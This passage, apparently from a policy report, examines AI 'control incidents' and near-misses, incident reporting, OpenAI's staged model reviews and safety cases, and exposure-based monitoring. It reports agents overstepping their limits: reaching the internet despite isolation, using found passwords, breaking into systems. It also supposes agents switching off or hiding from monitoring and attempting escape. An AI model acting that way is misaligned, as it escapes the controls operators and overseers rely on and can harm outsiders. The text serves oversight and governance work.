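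The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep people in control. It can occur during development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so it isn't a control incident if an agent obeys a command that a hacker hid in a web page. The visa applications probably count as one, because the model was told to use a practice form and nobody told it to find the real one.

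A control incident can also involve a developer's own mistake, since the examples include agents that exploit a "misconfiguration introduced by human error". Under the new definition, Anthropic could still blame its break-ins on a misconfiguration, as it did in its letter to Congress, but it would also have to consider whether a control incident had occurred.

The agencies' descriptions of control incidents vary slightly. In its 20 October press release, the NSA describes them as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that switched off its own monitoring inside a sealed test and did nothing else could count as an incident under the guidance but not under the NSA's shorter description. The guidance is the better rule for developers to follow, because such an event shows that a safeguard has failed before anyone outside is harmed.

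A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might find a working password to another company's system during a test and start to use it just as the test ends. Near-misses are useful partly because they are more common than incidents, which makes a change in risk easier to detect. Suppose a developer normally has 100 near-misses and two incidents a year. If the risk doubles, it can expect four incidents, but a year with four or more would happen by chance about one time in seven even if the risk had not changed. A rise from 100 near-misses to 200 would be very unlikely to happen by chance, though it could mean that staff had become better at reporting them.

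Candid reports also create legal risks. Hoefer notes that a report of what failed and when engineers knew would help other developers prevent the next incident, but would help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. Fear of legal claims therefore discourages companies from reporting problems found in tests as well as problems found in use.

In the Philadelphia case, the police complained that Anthropic took roughly two months to detect and report the false tip. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about it, so a reporting deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, would not count those weeks. Faster reporting would have made little difference unless Anthropic had also monitored its tests more closely.

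NIST had been collecting views on incidents since before the summer. Its report IR 8621 presents the views of participants in the May workshop. According to NIST, the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, and describes gaps in how organisations prepare for and respond to them. NIST plans to update its general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents and to explore new resources for model developers.

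Responsibility for monitoring is easier to assign during a test than after deployment, when developers, operators and users share it in ways NIST still wants to clarify. In a test, the developer runs the model, sets its task and keeps the logs, so the developer is usually responsible if monitoring is poor, though a contractor that built or ran the test may be too.

### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI announced its first changes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It promised to secure its research systems and to expand monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. It had also paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. By November it had divided a model's life into three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next. The table follows the account in 日本時事新聞.

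| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated systems, for training and tests | Isolation and monitoring | Whether the model behaves as intended and is easy to monitor |
| Staff use | In employees' daily work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment training, filters against misuse, and monitoring | More safety tests, outside testing of the most capable models, and a review of alerts from staff use |
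| Release | With customers and the public | Alignment training, filters, and investigation after the event | None, but monitoring continues |

OpenAI now monitors everything its frontier models produce in the first two stages, including during training and evaluation. It also considers what it learns from employees' use of a model when deciding whether to release it. Reviewers look again at any alerts from that use before customers get the model, so the same alerts serve as monitoring in one stage and evaluation for the next.

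An incident on 20 September tested part of this arrangement. An agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

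OpenAI has since introduced a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A faster switch alone would have saved little time in September, because most of the delay came before anyone used the switch. OpenAI's monitoring now also stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. This removes the wait for a decision, but only when the monitoring detects the problem.

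OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documents should be compulsory before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use them.

A safety case for a training run might start by claiming that the agents will not reach any outside system. Its supporting claims could be that the network blocks all outside traffic, that monitoring would detect a breach, and that staff could stop the agents before they did serious damage. Each would need its own evidence. If the developer's strongest models had tried 300 times to escape and failed every time, the 3/n bound would put the chance of success per attempt at about 1% or less, provided the attempts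 were independent and typical of what the agents would try. That bound would be far too weak for a run with thousands of agents, so the case would have to rely more on the other claims.

The supporting claims may also fail together. An agent that got around the network controls might use the same weakness to hide from the monitoring, so a good safety case must explain why one failure would not cause another. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

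Like an audit, a safety case ends in a conclusion that others can examine, but the developer writes it about its own work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. The company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI has also begun to let outside groups assess its monitoring, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

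### Exposure or release?

These cases could mean that "post-deployment" is the wrong label, and that monitoring should depend on a system's exposure to the world, meaning what it can reach and whom it can affect. A test on old hospital records involves no exposure, and a silent trial involves very little. An unreleased agent with an internet connection may have more exposure than a released product that only sorts invoices. On this view, the company in the earlier example should have begun full monitoring of its coding agent by March, before its staff or customers used it.

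The idea fits established practice outside AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that monitoring and review run alongside every stage of the process in most risk-management standards. Software developers have also long moved quality checks earlier in their work, which Rao and colleagues describe as "shifting left". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, similarly allows risk assessment throughout a model's life, with evidence from tests, monitoring after release and investigations of incidents.

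But an operator can be wrong about a system's exposure. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents in its July evaluation off the internet, so a plan based on what they were supposed to reach would have included little monitoring. A better plan would consider what they could reach if the containment failed. That requires judging the agents' abilities, which the test is often meant to measure. It is safer to monitor every test of the most capable agents from the start, though doing the same for a triage model that can only output a number would waste money.

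A release line is still useful because someone has to decide that a system is ready and answer for that decision. Exposure can grow in small steps, from ten employees to a thousand and then to 1% of customers, without anyone declaring the system fit for use. A company could keep calling it a trial. EU law prevents this for high-risk systems by requiring a declaration before the first sale.

However, the line does not protect people harmed before it is crossed. Neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police had bought a product or agreed to take part in a test. A declaration signed before release would have come too late for them, and in Hugging Face's case none would have been signed.

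The two views are compatible if monitoring starts with the first test that could affect an outsider, and a named person has to approve each large increase in exposure. OpenAI's reviews come close to this, with one decision before staff use and another before release. If safety cases became compulsory, they would add a decision before training continued. The weakness is that the company sets these lines and judges for itself whether a model may cross them, whereas a public authority can enforce the EU's line. Regulators would find the earlier lines harder to enforce because outsiders can see a sale but usually can't see a test.

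A committee that reviews every small change may also come to treat approval as routine and read each case less carefully than one that meets twice a year. It would make sense to require a new approval only when a system gains a new kind of access, such as to the internet, the company's source code or the public, and to leave smaller changes to monitoring.
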